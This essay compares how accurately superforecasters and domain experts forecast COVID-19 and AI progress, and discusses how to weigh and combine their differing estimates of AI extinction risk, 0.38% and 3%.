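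Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts from a human crowd between October 2020 and March 2021 for *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than the model ensemble's on cases and 26% higher on deaths. They suggest that people can take account of things that are hard to include in a model. When German cases peaked in November, for instance, the human forecasters adjusted fastest, possibly because they knew about the partial lockdown announced on 2 November. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate better than most people can judge.

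Bosse and colleagues recruited this crowd mainly from a centre for infectious-disease modelling in London, and 17 of the 32 participants called themselves experts in forecasting or epidemiology. They were not a group of amateurs. The crowd was also small, with a typical forecast combining the answers of six people. If anything, the study shows that people with relevant training can beat models at predicting case numbers without using a model of their own. The crowd was also badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the number of cases only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead.

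### Good Judgment's review of its own forecasts

The strongest numbers for superforecasters are in Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022), the company's review of nine questions about when normal life would return. The superforecasters' combined forecasts scored below 0.2 on eight of the nine and averaged about 0.10, where 0 is perfect. They scored 0.007 both on when New York City's schools would resume teaching in person and on when American football or baseball would start a regular season. Their comments on baseball and on Disney World stressed how much money the owners would lose by staying closed.

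These are good scores, but they come from Good Judgment's review of its own forecasts. The review compares them with press reports and remarks by public figures, which the company selected and most of which gave no probabilities. No panel of experts answered the same questions, so we can't tell from the scores whether the superforecasters were better or the questions were easy. The review also gives two different scores for the Tokyo Olympics, 0.086 in its table and 0.109 in its text, and only the first meets the company's standard for "highly accurate" (below 0.1).

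The choice of questions also matters. Superforecasters answered more than 40 COVID-19 questions that resolved between March 2020 and August 2021, including some on case and death counts, but the review scores only the nine on reopening. The earliest of those nine opened on 24 April 2020, a month after the WHO's case count passed 200,000. Good Judgment nevertheless concludes that its pandemic forecasts offered a valuable signal "from the outset".

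Reopening may also be the kind of subject that suits superforecasters best. Marc Koehler, a vice president of the company, told Law that epidemiologists give the best answers about how a virus spreads through a herd, but that human forecasters excel when the herd is made up of people who make decisions and governments that set rules. This is plausible and fits the German and Polish results on cases. But the superforecasters' worst score, about 0.30, was also on a government decision, about when German football would readmit spectators. Fans returned in September. The superforecasters had favoured the correct answer from early July, but moved away from it in mid-August after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out the return of fans.

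The public figures were sometimes right. Law's article opens with Anthony Fauci, the leading US government expert on infectious disease, who said in late May 2020 that there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. Steve Roth, a superforecaster, thought that was unrealistic and expected one in mid-2021. US regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020. Roth's forecast was not the superforecasters' aggregate, but a review that chose this example would have made the expert look better.

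## Does the COVID-19 record tell us whose AI forecasts to trust?

COVID-19 forecasts give little reason to trust either superforecasters or AI experts over the other. Neither practised forecasters nor experts had a consistent lead during the pandemic, and the AI estimates that people most want to compare are about whether a single event will happen by 2100. Forecasts of AI progress whose deadlines have passed are better evidence. The AI experts did somewhat better than the superforecasters on those, though both groups did badly.

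The disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, reports these figures in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The groups had started at 0.5% and 6%. Karger says that the debate may have moved the experts, or the news at the time may have. (Elsewhere in the interview Karger gives the AI figures as 1% and 6%, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* those are the medians for extinction from any cause.)

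The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear war as well as AI. A reader of the announcement quoted the tournament's figures for extinction by nuclear war, which were 0.55% from the experts on that subject and 0.074% from the superforecasters. The experts' figure is 7.4 times as high, close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how easily any disaster could wipe out humanity, which knowing more about AI wouldn't settle.

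### The case for each group

The argument for trusting superforecasters is that, as Karger puts it, they were accurate and well calibrated on important geopolitical questions, at least over short periods. The argument for trusting experts is that AI changes so fast that only people working at its frontier understand where it is going.

People who doubt the superforecasters' estimate point out that other skilled forecasters disagree with it. One reader of the announcement noted that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record, both did very well in a 2023 forecasting contest and both estimate a higher risk from AI than the average superforecaster does. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample, picked by someone who also thinks the risk is high. Still, it shows that skilled forecasters don't all arrive at a number near 0.38%.

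The experts' estimate has a selection problem. Two analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%), so those who stayed may have been unusual. Karger suspects that selection also worked the other way, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which would leave a group more worried than superforecasters usually are.

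Karger declined to say which group to believe. He said both could be wrong in the same direction, so the truth might not lie between their estimates. He also said there is very little research on how well anyone forecasts such unlikely events. If something with a one-in-a-million chance doesn't happen, nobody can tell whether the person who said 1% was wrong. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but the organisers hadn't tested for it.

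### Who relies on the COVID-19 results?

Much of the case for superforecasters doesn't rely on COVID-19. Karger's version mentions only geopolitical questions, and Rodriguez initially trusted superforecasters because of books about them. Their general reputation has some support. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences, and crowds on public platforms are not superforecasters.

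Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin cite two COVID-19 results, the Metaculus comparison and the Hypermind study, among other evidence in their Institute for Progress article, where they suggest that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without forecasting training. They had been more sceptical a year earlier in their review for Arb, which Leech wrote under the username technicalities. They considered COVID-19 studies alongside research on politics and other subjects, and wrote that forecasters and health professionals had performed about equally well in the best study they found. In other studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good aggregate forecast.

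For AI forecasts, they advised looking beyond generalists to machine-learning researchers who are keen on forecasting. They argued that forecasters need to understand how performance improves with scale to predict what larger models will be able to do. Choosing researchers with good forecasting records would keep the benefits of forecasting skill and might make other researchers less hostile to forecasting. They were only 40% confident in this advice, and the whole review took about two weeks of one person's work. The suggestion is sensible, but it isn't a finding that AI experts forecast better.

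Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc. replied that most of the studies in the review hadn't included any superforecasters, so it was hard to draw conclusions about them. He also wanted to combine experts and forecasters as much as possible rather than choose between them. The Hypermind study supports that approach, since experts with forecasting experience did best in it.

### How forecasting AI differs from forecasting an epidemic

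Most of the COVID-19 forecasts covered periods between a week and nine months, while a forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers 78 years. Even within the pandemic, accuracy fell quickly when forecasts were made further ahead. Computer models' error in forecasting US deaths was three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week, according to Medical Xpress (2022). Which group forecasts better can also depend on how far ahead they forecast, as it did with Metaculus users and the modellers. The superforecasters' record covers questions of up to about two years.

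Nobody knows how far forecasting skill, whether human or AI, carries over to unfamiliar kinds of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that AI systems equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and says researchers now need to learn how their success declines on other kinds.

Pandemic forecasters also got frequent feedback, and the modellers' case forecasts improved once they had it. People forecasting extinction get no such feedback, and those forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have had hardly any. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

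COVID-19 forecasters could start from daily counts of cases and deaths. The nearest equivalents in AI are trends in computing power and scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Sarma and colleagues think the trends in computing power are useful for prediction, but note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. These series can help someone forecast next year's models, but they don't measure the chance of extinction.

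The groups may also disagree about the base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. Earlier epidemics provided a rough base rate for COVID-19, but much of the argument about AI is over what counts as similar. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies will start with a probability of extinction near zero, because none of them wiped out humanity, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species will start much higher.

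Self-selection is worse in AI as well. Epidemiologists didn't choose their careers because they expected COVID-19 to be severe, but many people study AI risk because they already believed it was high, so their estimates are partly why they count as experts. Other AI experts have a financial or professional interest in the technology and may play down the danger. Leech and Yagudin make the more general point that experts may be unable to give their true opinion because of their jobs or reputations. This also affects epidemiologists who advise governments, but their forecasts could soon be checked against COVID-19 deaths.

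### AI forecasts that have come due

Practised forecasters did badly in early tests of AI forecasts. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, published their predictions for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The best model then scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that their forecasts were so high. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset.

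In mid-2022 Steinhardt forecast the July 2023 scores himself, and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, fell at the 66th. The 50th percentile would have matched his central estimate. These are only two forecasts by one expert, and he already knew that progress had been faster than the first forecasts implied.

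The XPT gave both groups the same questions at the same time. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to four results that AI systems later achieved. One of these results was on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
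| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score is 1.64 for the superforecasters and 1.17 for the experts. The experts' score is 29% lower (better), but answering 50% every time would have scored 0.50. The olympiad result surprised both groups most. Several AI systems later got every problem right at the 2026 olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

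The experts' lead may come from optimism about their own field as much as from knowledge of it. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

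Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved, and on those superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Karger had expected a muddled result like this, with the experts perhaps ahead on AI. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend, or one that assumed nothing would change. The Institute also found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The AI experts' better forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence for their 3% risk estimate.

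### Newer forecasts

The Institute now collects forecasts more often through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its early forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

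Experts have also made very large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

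Not every forecast was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and underestimated only the fifth by a wide margin. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%.

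By spring 2026 the two groups on the panel had come to largely agree on how fast AI would progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. Because the superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts, the earlier pattern is a poor guide to which group is too cautious today.

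### The comparison with exponential growth in early 2020

Some writers use COVID-19 to make a different argument about AI. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, in September 2025, and Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, in February 2026, compared people who dismiss rapid AI progress with those who dismissed the virus while case numbers were still small. They argue that both groups look at the current level and ignore how fast it is doubling. Experts can make this mistake as easily as forecasters can. The superforecasters' 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases fits it well, as do the infectious-disease modellers' low case forecasts in March 2020.

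Todd admits to a related mistake, not having fully appreciated that under steady exponential growth, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

However, the LEAP panel's recent forecasts don't show neglect of exponential growth. In April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success, as measured by the research group METR, was one that would take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Both imply that the length would double about every seven months. METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed, so the panel got the timing wrong even though it had assumed fast growth.

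Exponential growth also ends, and it is hard to say when. During COVID-19, computer models predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, according to UMass Amherst. Forecasters at least know that epidemics slow because people become immune or change their behaviour. There is less agreement about what would slow AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI does enough of the research to make up for it.

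Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is. In a later project that Karger describes, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk spent up to 100 hours each on the question. The sceptics and the worried group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important areas by 2100, but the sceptics put the risk from AI by then at 0.1% and the worried group put it at 25%. Participants also estimated how much various events before 2030 would change their minds, and expected even the most informative one to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

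### Combining 0.38% and 3%

Someone who needs a single number can combine the two estimates instead of choosing between them. One common method averages the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as roughly as large as one from 1% to 10%. A probability of 0.38% is odds of about 1 to 262, and 3% is about 1 to 32. Giving each group half the weight means multiplying 262 by 32.3 and taking the square root:

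√(262 × 32.3) ≈ 92, or odds of 1 to 92, which is a probability of about 1.1%.

Giving superforecasters two-thirds of the weight lowers the answer to 0.8%, and giving them one-third raises it to 1.5%. The averaging method matters about as much as the weights, since an ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.7%.

The evidence on accuracy supports only small departures from equal weights. If each group's weight is inversely proportional to its error, the 3% advantage for experienced forecasters in the Hypermind study would give them 51% of the weight, and the combined forecast would still be about 1.1%. Under the same rule, the AI experts' 29% advantage on the four XPT questions would give them 58%, and the combined forecast would be about 1.3%. A combined forecast of 0.38% or 3% would require ignoring one group completely, and neither group has shown a lead nearly large enough to justify that.

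A combined figure can still hide how much depends on the disagreement. Rodriguez mentions Matt Clancy's study of whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, in which the results changed greatly depending on whose forecasts he used. In such cases, Karger advises running the calculation once with 0.3% and once with 3%. If the decision is the same both times, it doesn't matter which group is right. If it changes, the decision-maker should be much less confident in the answer.
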